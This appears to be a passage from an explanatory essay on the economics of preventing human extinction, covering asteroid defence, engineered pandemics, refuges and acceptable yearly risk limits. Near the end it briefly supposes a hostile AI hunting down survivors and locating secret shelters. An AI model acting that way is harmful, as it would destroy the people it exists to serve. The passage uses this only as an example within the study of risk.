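| 1.6 million years | $2.50 |
| 90,000 years (yearly risk falls to 0.001 percent after one century) | $44 |
| 1,000 years (0.1 percent yearly risk throughout) | $4,000 |
| About 100 years (1 percent yearly discount on lives) | $40,000 |
| 40 years | $100,000 |
| About 33 years (3 percent yearly discount on lives) | $120,000 |

(The rows with a discount assume that the spending is spread over the century in step with the risk.)

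According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, rich countries usually consider a year of healthy life worth buying for less than $100,000. Matheny's estimate is 40,000 times lower than that, and the $4,000 version is 25 times lower. The best charities can save a life for about $3,500, or $70 per year of life if the person lives another fifty years. Asteroid defence is more cost-effective than these charities only if humanity can expect to last more than about 57,000 years.

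A government that already spends $100,000 to save a year of life has reason to fund the system on almost any view of the future. A donor whose alternative is to give to the best charities has reason to fund it only if they believe that lives in the distant future count and that there will be a great many of them.

Matheny also argued that asteroid defence would be worth paying for if humanity had only one generation left. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his remark that the usual values for a statistical life would then justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year.

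This range is too high for extinction-level asteroids alone. At one in 100 million a year, an impact that killed ten billion people would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, worth less than $1 billion at $9 million each. The sum probably includes smaller asteroids, which hit far more often. NASA estimated in 1992 that an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide could kill a quarter of humanity, and the chance of such an impact was about 1 in 5,000 per century. That comes to about 3,800 expected deaths a year, or $15 billion to $30 billion at $4 million to $8 million each. The remark therefore supports asteroid defence but gives little support to preventing extinction in particular.

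Boslough (2019) quotes the British astronomer Martin Rees as saying that the right amount to spend is only $1 billion a year. Rees assumed that an impact kills a billion people every few million years, which is several times less often than NASA's figure implies.

Matheny also made an argument that doesn't involve counting lives. According to a Lifeboat Foundation post, he observed that people take extraordinary measures to save some endangered species, and thought it might be reasonable to do as much for humanity.

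### The same calculation for engineered diseases

Ten years later, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie applied the method to biological weapons and laboratory accidents. They kept Matheny's population and time span but rounded the years of life at stake down to 10¹⁶. There is no record of extinctions from disease comparable to the record of impact craters, so they estimated the risk in three ways.

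In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.05 percent from a natural pandemic and 2 percent from an engineered one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that these answers were probably highly subjective and unreliable.

Another estimate covered the risk from research that makes viruses more dangerous. An earlier risk assessment had put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident would start a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed only a quarter of the research happens in the United States. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

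They also extrapolated from past terrorism and war. Deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, under which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extending this pattern gives about a 1 in 70,000 chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people. If there is one biological attack a year, and one in ten attacks this deadly leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. The same reasoning for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million. These estimates assume that the pattern holds for attacks far deadlier than any that have happened.

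Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a plan to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, which would cost about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank expected such a plan to prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would reduce the extinction risk by only 1 percent, because anyone designing a disease to kill everyone would try to defeat medical countermeasures.

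The table gives their results, with a column added for a future of 1,000 years.

| Basis for the risk | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life | Cost with a 1,000-year future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05 to 2 percent | $0.13 to $5 | $125 to $5,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1.6 to 80 in a million | $31 to $1,600 | $31,000 to $1.6 million |
| Past terrorism and war | 50 to 140 in a million | $18 to $50 | $18,000 to $50,000 |

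The same spending would save a year of life for $250,000 to $2.5 million if its only benefit were to reduce the harm from biological attacks that kill tens of thousands of people. Even the most pessimistic extinction estimate is more than a hundred times cheaper. This comparison holds whatever the health plan costs, because a cheaper plan would improve both figures by the same factor. But it depends on the 1 percent figure, which was a guess made without data, and if humanity's future lasts only 1,000 years, the most pessimistic estimate is no longer clearly better.

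Millett and Snyder-Beattie also recalculated the costs for officials who care mainly about the near term. With future benefits discounted at 5 percent a year, the survey-based estimate is $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life saved, within what rich countries pay for health care. The other two estimates start at $190,000 and stay above $100,000 even at a 1 percent rate. The case for spending that ignores distant generations therefore depends entirely on the survey-based estimate, the one they trusted least. They recommended more research on the risks before anyone spends large sums.

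### Newberry's asteroid figures

By 2021, astronomers had carried out much of the detection that Matheny's plan called for. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), the philosopher Toby Newberry assessed what the actual programme had achieved. He put its total cost at about $600 million and assumed that advance warning would give a 1 in 20 chance of averting the damage, by deflecting the asteroid or sheltering people.

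For asteroids one to ten kilometres wide, Newberry counted only people killed in the disaster. The chance of an impact is 1 in 5,000, and it would kill 1.9 billion people. He estimated that the programme saved 19,000 lives in expectation, at $31,600 each. For larger asteroids, he assumed a 1 percent chance that an impact would kill everyone and counted 10¹⁴ future lives, assuming that humanity never leaves the Earth. With an impact chance of 1 in 1.5 million, the cost is $18,000 a life. Both figures are far below the $9 million that American agencies pay to save a life, but five to nine times what the best charities need to save one.

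At a hundred years per life, $18,000 per life is about $180 per year of life, 72 times Matheny's $2.50. Newberry's cheaper programme alone would have lowered the figure by a factor of 33, but other changes raised it by more. The largest is that Newberry assumes a 1 percent chance that humanity dies out after an impact, while Matheny treats extinction as certain. Newberry also assumes a lower chance of averting the disaster, which raises the cost another tenfold. If humanity instead spreads through the Solar System and produces 10²⁷ lives, each dollar saves about 500 million of them.

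Newberry also estimated that finishing the search would cost $1.2 billion, or $75,000 a life for the smaller asteroids and just under $1,800 for the larger ones. Both figures assume that the work would remove all the remaining risk. Applying the 1 in 20 chance used for past work raises the cost for the smaller asteroids to about $1.5 million a life. The $1,800 figure also assumes that 1 in 150 million is the chance of extinction. If it is the chance of an impact, as the earlier 1 in 1.5 million is, the 1 percent factor applies too, and the two adjustments together raise the cost to about $3.6 million a life. Either way, the search has already produced most of its benefit.

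### What the surveys had removed by 2026

Surveys show which asteroids are on course to hit the Earth, and so far they have found no large ones that are. By Newberry's figures, this knowledge alone cut the estimated chance of an impact by a one-to-ten-kilometre asteroid in the next century from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000, a reduction of about 96 percent. For larger asteroids, the estimated chance fell from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million, a reduction of about 99 percent.

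Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues (2023), in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years*, found that about 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide had been catalogued and that none of those threatens the Earth in the next 100 years. Beyond a century or two, small uncertainties in an orbit grow too large for astronomers to predict where along it the asteroid will be, so later generations will have to keep watching. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 discovered asteroids of this size and estimates that about 50 remain to be found.

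Astronomers know much less about smaller asteroids. NASA had found 11,373 wider than 140 metres and estimated that about 14,000 more had not yet been found. One of these could destroy a city or devastate a region, but it would not threaten humanity's survival. The surveys have therefore dealt with most of the danger that mattered in Matheny's calculation.

Deflection has advanced more slowly. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports that the first close pictures of the result, taken by the Hera spacecraft, show a crater across the full width of one face. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that officials still had no system ready to deflect an asteroid. An asteroid ten kilometres wide would have about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos.

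### Why the method works less well for AI

Asteroids suit this calculation because the rate at which they hit the Earth does not depend on what people do, and astronomers can measure it in several ways. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated five million objects, three of which hit the Earth, and estimated that one wider than 140 metres hits about every 11,000 years. An official American report in 2010 put the interval at 30,000 years. This threefold difference hardly matters to a result as low as $2.50, whereas the three estimates for biological risk differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

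AI catastrophes have no past rate, and their probability depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so economists have had to use people's opinions to estimate it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a popular term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the very low probabilities that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has given.

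That result gives the value of moving from a world with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain. Matheny's calculation also requires an estimate of how much of the risk a given sum of money removes. Engineers can estimate that for asteroids from telescopes and test missions, but no one has a comparable measurement for AI, where a safety project might remove a tenth of the risk or none of it.

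AI Impacts tried to estimate the cost of reducing AI risk by looking at other dangers. It estimated that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $58 billion a year through asteroid defence, $1.1 billion to $11.4 billion through cooling the planet artificially, and up to $3.5 trillion through cutting carbon emissions. The highest figure is about 3,000 times the lowest, and AI Impacts warns that none of them may apply to AI. It adds that the first money spent on a neglected problem often achieves the most, which would make AI safety cheaper than the comparison suggests. An agreement among developers not to race each other might also reduce part of the danger, and could cost society very little.

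## Whether a catastrophe would grow into extinction, from 2008

The value of preventing a disaster that kills most people depends on how likely the disaster is to lead to extinction. In Parfit's comparison, this is the chance that a war that kills 99 percent of people ends up killing everyone through the hunger and disorder that follow. Writers on particular dangers have mostly guessed at this probability. Matheny treated extinction as certain after a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth, while Newberry gave it a 1 percent chance. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a one in ten chance after a biological attack that kills more than five billion people.

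In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson used the sizes of past disasters to examine whether a catastrophe would grow into extinction. Bostrom and Ćirković published the chapter in their 2008 volume.

### Why the largest disasters cause most of the deaths

For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event exceeds some size *s* follows a power law:

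P(size > *s*) = *k* × *s*^(−*α*)

Here *k* sets how common the events are, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. If *α* is 0.5, disasters that kill ten times as many people are about 3.2 times as rare (10^0.5), so they cause about 3.2 times as many deaths in total.

Suppose that 1,000 disasters each kill at least 1,000 people, and that the exponent *α* is 0.5. About 684 of them kill fewer than 10,000 people each, for a total of about two million deaths. About two kill between 100 million and a billion each, for a total of about 680 million, and about one kills more than a billion. Most of the expected deaths come from the largest events whenever the exponent is below one, and from small events when it is above one.

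Hanson collected exponents from published studies. The last two columns show what each implies for a disaster ten times as large.

| Disaster | Exponent for deaths | How many times rarer | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes and terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 25 | × 0.4 |
| Floods | 1.35 | 22 | × 0.45 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 3.8 | × 2.6 |
| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 | 2.6 | × 3.9 |
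| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | 1.8 | × 5.5 |

He concluded that anyone willing to spend money to prevent ordinary wars or epidemics should spend far more to prevent enormous ones. He offered the power law only as a reference case, because the fits hold only for the range of event sizes in the data and other researchers dispute the choice of curve.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change the estimated probability of extreme events. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 70,000 chance that a terrorist attack kills more than five billion people corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. With the 1.4 in Hanson's list, the same calculation gives about 1 in 40 trillion.

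### From the disaster to the collapse

Hanson thinks most deaths in the largest disasters would come from the social collapse that follows. A modern economy needs electricity, water, food, transport and medicine, and a long failure in one can bring down the others. People also cooperate partly because they expect to deal with each other again. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may accept one when his life is at stake, and once others expect this, they stop making investments that someone might steal.

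Hanson's evidence is that losses seem to grow faster than the disasters that cause them. The energy of earthquakes has a power-law exponent of about 1, but deaths from them have an exponent of 0.41. If deaths rose smoothly with energy, an earthquake ten times as powerful would kill about 270 times as many people. He says social collapse may explain this gap, but not necessarily. Buildings that survive moderate shaking but fall in strong shaking would produce a similar pattern without any breakdown of order.

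### Disputes over the statistics of war

Later studies of wars found higher exponents, though still below one. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he found an exponent equivalent to 0.53 in the formula above. He reports it as 1.53 because his formula gives the chance of a war of exactly a given size. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used 565 conflicts since the year 1 and counted civilian deaths as well. They found an exponent equivalent to about 0.67, which makes a war ten times as large 4.6 times as rare. With either exponent, most expected deaths still come from the largest wars.

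Researchers disagree more about whether large wars have become rarer since 1945. Clauset counted five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths that began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years before 1940. He simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes, and 62 percent of them contained a quiet period at least as long and as peaceful as the actual one. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another century before anyone could confidently rule out luck. If the rate of war stays constant, the chance of a war as deadly for soldiers as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. An analysis of the same figures on a University of Oslo statistics blog reached partly different conclusions.

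Cirillo and Taleb side with Clauset. In their data, wars with more than five million deaths come 93 years apart on average, and the gaps vary so much that sixty years without one is weak evidence of a change.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars become large. From one year to the next, a war is about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier as it is to become that much less deadly. Civil wars tend to become less deadly once they are very large. Wars between states don't seem to, although the evidence comes from only 18 conflicts. This fits Hanson's remark that large wars often start as small ones that go wrong, so preventing small wars may be the best protection against large ones. He notes an important exception, that nuclear weapons may discourage small wars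 and encourage large ones.

### Past the end of the data

None of these records includes a war large enough to threaten extinction. According to Cirillo and Taleb, no conflict has killed more than 19 percent of the people alive, the share they give for China's Three Kingdoms period. Extending Clauset's curve to a war with a billion battle deaths gives a median wait of 1,339 years, according to Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*. But the curve has no upper limit, and an exponent below one implies an infinite average number of deaths, which is impossible because wars cannot kill more people than exist.

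Anyone who extends the curve to the whole population must therefore decide how it bends near the end. Hanson gives two versions. In the first, deaths rise with the severity of the disaster until nobody is left. This hard cutoff suits a disaster in which survival depends on the strength of the event and hardly on who or where someone is. It gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that war kills everyone. Hanson puts deadly earthquakes at a third of the frequency of wars, so the same rule absurdly implies that an earthquake would exterminate humanity about once every 3,000 years.

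The second version has a soft cutoff, because people differ in health, wealth, skills and distance from the disaster. If *S* is the severity, *T* the population and *D* the number of deaths, then

1 ÷ *D* = 1 ÷ *S* + 1 ÷ *T*

In Hanson's model, a disaster with a severity equal to the population kills half of it. One ten times as severe kills 91 percent, and one a hundred times as severe kills 99 percent. Because killing the remaining survivors takes ever larger increases in severity, Hanson estimates the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people at about 1 in 500,000.

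Cirillo and Taleb use another formula to keep deaths below the total population. They used it to better estimate the average size of a war. For conflicts above their threshold, scaled to today's population, they got about 37 million deaths, twice the average in their records. They did not apply the formula to extinction, but under it the number of survivors would fall much faster as severity rises than under Hanson's soft cutoff. Reducing eight billion people to 100 would take a severity about 18 times the population, compared with 80 million times under Hanson's formula.

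The table gives the answer to Parfit's practical question under each assumption, using each source's own exponent for war.

| How the curve bends | Share of wars killing over 99 percent that leave fewer than 100 people |
|---|---|
| Hanson's hard cutoff | over 99 percent |
| Cirillo and Taleb's formula | about 40 percent |
| Hanson's soft cutoff | about 0.4 percent |

The three curves are almost identical up to 19 percent, where the evidence stops, so the historical record can't show which is right. Finding out requires studying how people would die or survive.

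### A refuge for a hundred people

Hanson assumes that humanity would survive if a hundred people remained close together, since groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. A hundred people could not run an industrial economy, and perhaps not even farms. They might begin as hunter-gatherers and return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Matheny cited this argument and called the delay a small setback compared to extinction. It is about 1 percent of the 1.6 million years he expected humanity to last.

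Under the soft cutoff, some disasters leave humanity just below the number it needs, and a refuge could make up the difference. Under the hard cutoff this almost never happens, so the only useful policy is prevention. Hanson calculates that halving the number of survivors humanity needs would cut the rate of extinction by about 25 percent. Reducing that number from a thousand to ten, perhaps with stored sperm, would then divide the rate by between six and seven. (He writes fifty, which doesn't match his 25 percent.) He also notes that scattered survivors might have to number many thousands, more than he assumed. If humanity needed 10,000, the 0.4 percent in the table would become about 2.5 percent.

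The case for a refuge of this kind depends almost entirely on future generations, because it is a very expensive way to save the people inside it. Karim Jebari's *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2014) starts from the $2 billion cost of a nuclear submarine with a crew of 155, and allows for a shelter that costs ten times as much. Even if a catastrophe were certain, spending $20 billion to save 150 people would come to more than $130 million per life. But if the shelter had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and extinction would prevent Matheny's 160 trillion future lives, it would save 160 million lives in expectation at $125 each.

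The refuge has to survive both the disaster and the social collapse that follows. Hanson imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, because desperate survivors might loot anything they could find. He suggests filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since machines would soon break and most books would be of little practical use.

Jebari insists that people should live in the shelter all the time, because someone infected before the alarm by a microbe with a long incubation period could carry it inside. He proposes about 150 people aged 18 to 40, drafted for a year or so, as jurors are, and quarantined before they enter. The shelter would need its own small nuclear reactor and a way to produce food for decades. Residents might have to vote before opening the door, or it might lock automatically for a while after a steep fall in the world's stock markets.

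### How often a refuge would make the difference

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, treats a refuge as useful only if a global catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can help civilization recover in a way that nobody outside could. He reviewed the proposed catastrophes and found few that meet the second and third conditions.

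| What the catastrophe does | Examples | What a refuge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people in refuges too | Hostile AI, strangelets | Almost nothing |
| Leaves plenty of survivors | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Almost nothing |
| Damages the environment for a very long time | Climate change, supernovae | Little |
| Quickly kills everyone without protection | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bomb | Possibly survival itself |
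| Stops food production | Asteroid impact, supervolcano, nuclear winter | Perhaps food that others cannot seize |
| Breaks down the modern economy | Very severe war or pandemic | Perhaps an organized group with the right skills |

Earthquakes are his clearest case against extending a power law. Rock breaks under too much pressure, so earthquakes probably cannot get much stronger than the 1960 one in Chile, which was nowhere near a global catastrophe. For nuclear war, he cites a 1979 estimate by an office of the US Congress that an all-out exchange would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of Russians within thirty days. The danger of extinction would come later, from hunger.

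Some existing facilities and communities could also serve as refuges. Switzerland has bunker space for its entire population, with enough food for four and a half months. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each able to stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than a hundred peoples live with little or no outside contact and know how to feed themselves without modern technology. Beckstead finds it hard to see how a disaster could kill all of them and spare a purpose-built refuge. He suspects that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would do more good than building refuges.

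Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) are more hopeful in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, published in the same volume of *Futures*. They argue that in many catastrophes, isolated refuges could keep some people alive to rebuild afterwards. The disagreement is partly about what would happen outside the refuges. If a few armed groups would survive anyway by holding the grain stores, a refuge adds little. But if fighting or fair sharing left everyone outside with too little to live on, a refuge might hold the only survivors.

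Islands offer some of the same isolation without new construction, and *Futures* and other journals have published several studies of them. *Islands as refuges for surviving* compares existing islands by type of risk and budget. *No Place to Hide?* favours large islands such as New Zealand and Australia, where the sea moderates the climate and governments can close the borders. Small islands such as Tuvalu are exposed to rising seas and tsunamis, and their economies are too small to supply them. Even a large island could soon run short of any fuel or medicine it does not make.

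### Whether survivors would rebuild

Several things suggest that a small remnant would survive. The EA Forum post *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* considers a catastrophe that kills 99.99 percent of people and leaves 800,000, and calls extinction as a direct result "fairly unlikely". After a disaster that darkened the sky, survivors would need unusual ways of producing food for a decade at most, and radioactive fallout would not be widespread enough to kill everyone at once. Beckstead adds that huge volcanic eruptions, such as Toba about 74,000 years ago, never wiped out our ancestors, although a much smaller share of people today know how to hunt or farm.

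The 800,000 people in that example are a hundredth of the 80 million who would survive Parfit's second outcome. If the author is right, Hanson's soft cutoff is more accurate for this kind of disaster than the hard one.

Whether survivors would ever rebuild industry is much less clear. Hanson thinks the loss of some natural resources would hardly matter, because growth does not seem to depend much on them. Jebari worries that the remaining coal and oil are hard to extract without advanced technology. He would stock his shelter with solar cells, small factories and a copy of as much scientific knowledge as possible. Beckstead raises a cultural obstacle, citing the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that modern industry grew from particular European practices around science and might never have appeared without them. If Mokyr is right, even survivors who knew those practices might fail,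 and isolated peoples would have worse odds.

Industry spread across the world from one region, and nobody can estimate from a single case how often it would develop. If humanity stayed at subsistence forever, that would be permanent stagnation, one of Bostrom's kinds of existential catastrophe. The chance that a disaster ruins humanity's future is therefore higher than the chance that it kills everyone, by an unknown amount.

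### What this does to the priority of extinction

The value of preventing a smaller catastrophe depends heavily on the chance that it would lead to extinction. In the earlier example, a government can remove either a 2 percent chance of a war that kills 99 percent of people or a 1 percent chance of one that kills everyone. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people count, removing the second danger saves about five trillion lives in expectation. Removing the first saves about 40 billion if the smaller war has a 0.4 percent chance of ending humanity, and about four trillion if that chance is 40 percent.

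Even at the lower figure, most of the smaller war's importance comes from its effect on the future. Its immediate deaths, weighted by the 2 percent chance, come to only 158 million. On Sagan's count of future lives, the future loss outweighs the immediate deaths if such a war has more than about a 1 in 63,000 chance of ending humanity. The threshold is that low because the count assumes a long future. If humanity could expect only another thousand years, with 80 billion lives to come, it would rise to about 1 in 10.

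A person who accepts the total view and expects humanity to have a long future has strong reasons to prevent disasters that would kill nearly everyone, but much weaker reasons to prevent those that would kill a tenth of humanity, unless these smaller disasters tend to grow. Parfit ranks extinction as much worse than a near-total disaster, but this ranking is less secure than his comparison suggests because it assumes the survivors would recover.

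Hazards also differ in whether they would target the last survivors, and a war, an asteroid or a volcano would not. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction, since it would have to reach almost everyone and be extremely lethal or make people sterile. It could still contribute alongside other disasters. The review cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

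Someone who engineered a pathogen to kill everyone could try to close these gaps. Beckstead imagines such an attacker spraying it from aircraft over isolated peoples, or designing it to spread through animals. He still counts this among the few cases where a refuge might hold the only survivors, or at least the only ones able to rebuild an advanced civilization. Jebari's permanently occupied shelter addresses the problem of hidden infection, but it would have to be built and occupied before the outbreak.

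Refuges would help least against hostile AI. Beckstead groups it with alien invasion because such a powerful adversary would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors it found. Jebari's plan relies on keeping the shelter's location a state secret, but a hostile AI might be better than governments at finding things out.

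## Setting an acceptable annual risk of extinction, 2004 to 2009

Posner and Matheny tried to estimate the value of reducing the risk of extinction. Safety regulators often start instead by asking how large a yearly risk anyone may impose on the public. If a similar limit applies to extinction, a society that exceeds it has to reduce the risk, even if spending the money elsewhere would save more lives.

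### The Brookhaven safety report

The debate over such a limit grew out of the collider whose risk Posner later valued in dollars. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, the worry about strangelets seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm fears of black holes. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press kept asking whether the collider was safe. Wilczek and three other physicists then wrote a safety report.

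Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that strange matter could cause a catastrophe only if it were stable, small lumps of it lasted, the lumps carried a negative charge, and the collisions produced them. The team thought each of these conditions unlikely and concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe.

They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Moon for billions of years. These have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei there without turning the Moon into strange matter. The comparison with the collider is imperfect, partly because strangelets made on the Moon would move faster than those made in the collider and be less likely to react with the matter around them.

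Evidence of this kind gives only an upper bound on the risk, and the true risk may be zero. The Moon's survival implied that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 billion under some assumptions about strangelets, but only below 1 in 100,000 under others. Three other physicists, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, used the rate at which stars explode to get a bound of 1 in 50 million.

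### Multiplying by everyone alive

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published the following year, argued that these bounds were not reassuring by themselves. People who know only that a risk lies below some figure should ask whether they would accept it at that figure. With six billion people alive, the expected number of deaths at the 1 in 50 million bound is

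6 billion ÷ 50 million = 120

At the bound of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths in a population of 6 billion is 60,000. Kent thought that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Anyone who dislikes risk should find a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths. De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die.

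Most people ignore a 1 in 50 million risk of their own death, which Kent compares to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But the collider would impose that risk on everyone at once, and nobody outside the laboratory had agreed to it.

The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A risk at that bound would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the team removed the phrase and said that they did not attempt to decide what limit was acceptable. They still relied on their theoretical arguments, which Kent left aside. His criticism therefore shows only that the bounds could not prove the collider safe, not that it was dangerous.

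Kent found one earlier figure for an acceptable risk. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

To get a better-founded limit, Kent turned to the British rules for nuclear waste. They do not allow a risk above one in a million a year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Giving the same weight to each expected death, he calculated the limit for an accident that kills everyone:

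(5 ÷ 6 billion) × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

This limit, which counts only people now alive, is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. Kent thought the acceptable figure should be well below it because people are averse to risk. He then added the 100 quadrillion future people whom Posner had mentioned, assuming ten billion people alive at a time for a billion years. That is ten million times as many lives, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent acknowledged that anyone who doesn't think killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone would reject this second step.

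Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had considered a much looser limit, the asteroid test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. People can also do something about asteroids, so the danger from them is not unavoidable.

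### Yearly risk and total risk

A yearly limit can look strict and still permit a large total risk. If the chance of extinction is *r* each year, the chance that it happens within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ, or approximately 1 − e^(−*r* × *t*)

At an annual risk of one in a million for a million years, *r* × *t* is 1 and the chance of extinction over the whole period is about 63 percent. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100 percent, which is too high because it counts each year's risk in full even though humanity may already have died out.

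Dar and his colleagues had written that their result meant the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so their bound allows a 63 percent chance that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time. The asteroid test permits the same total risk over a billion years. The test also applies to only one activity at a time, so a thousand activities that each barely passed it would together create a risk of 1 in a million a year.

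### Tonn's obligations to future generations

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, began with duties instead of death rates. Bruce Tonn, who works in futures studies, derives a numerical limit from each of three obligations:

- *Fairness* towards future generations.
- *Unfinished business*, a phrase that recalls Bennett's reason for wanting humanity to continue.
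- *Maintaining options*, so that future generations can choose their own paths.

All three limits are at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in 100 quintillion. Kent's method would also give 10⁻²⁰ if the number of lives at stake were Sagan's 500 trillion (5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 5 × 10¹⁴). This agreement only weakly supports Tonn's limit, because Kent's figure changes in inverse proportion to the assumed number of future people.

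Tonn later put less emphasis on numbers. *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025), written with a physician, lists preventing extinction alongside leaving behind sustainable societies, protecting what is essential to being human, and keeping options open. It sets no numerical limit for any of them. Tonn and Tonn suggest talking about children and grandchildren, because people find distant generations too abstract.

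### The risk that nature already imposes

The natural risk of extinction alone may exceed limits this strict. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the time humans have already survived to estimate how high that risk could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk from all natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be one in ten. They conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived are a fair guide, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

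This method may be flawed because only survivors can look back at their history. If intelligent observers always needed 200,000 years to develop science, they would find a record at least that long even if most species like theirs had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias. If science could arise early by chance, the survivors of a very dangerous world would mostly be those who developed it quickly, so they would see a short history. In the simplest model, the ceiling on annual risk then rises by less than a factor of two. The method fails if science must take nearly 200,000 years, which they think implausible.

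The table shows the total risk at each yearly rate, if the rate never changes. It treats Tonn's figure as a yearly limit.

| Yearly risk | Chance of extinction in a million years | In a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (probable ceiling on natural risk) | 68 percent | almost certain |
| 1 in a billion (asteroid test) | 0.1 percent | 63 percent |
| 10⁻¹⁵ (Kent, people now alive) | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
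| 10⁻²⁰ (Tonn) | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10⁻²² (Kent, with future people) | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 trillion |

The first row is an upper bound, so the natural risk could be much smaller, but asteroids alone put it far above Tonn's limit. Even after the surveys reduced the estimated chance of a large impact to 1 in 150 million per century, the annual risk is still about seven billion times his limit. By that standard humanity has never been safe enough, and nothing it can do soon would change that. *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, which applies a similar framework to other species, nevertheless claims that humanity meets the standard for its own extinction "by chance, not by design", which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 10⁻²⁰.

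### When a society must act

The risks that people create are probably much larger than the natural ones, and humanity's survival over 200,000 years is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. In the informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, which Bostrom cites, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. Spread evenly, this is about 0.23 percent a year, more than twice Stern's 0.1 percent and roughly 200 quadrillion times Tonn's limit.

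Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, say that no existing estimate of the risk uses a rigorous method. They compare several ways to improve the estimates, from asking experts about specific extinction scenarios to simulating many possible worlds on a computer.

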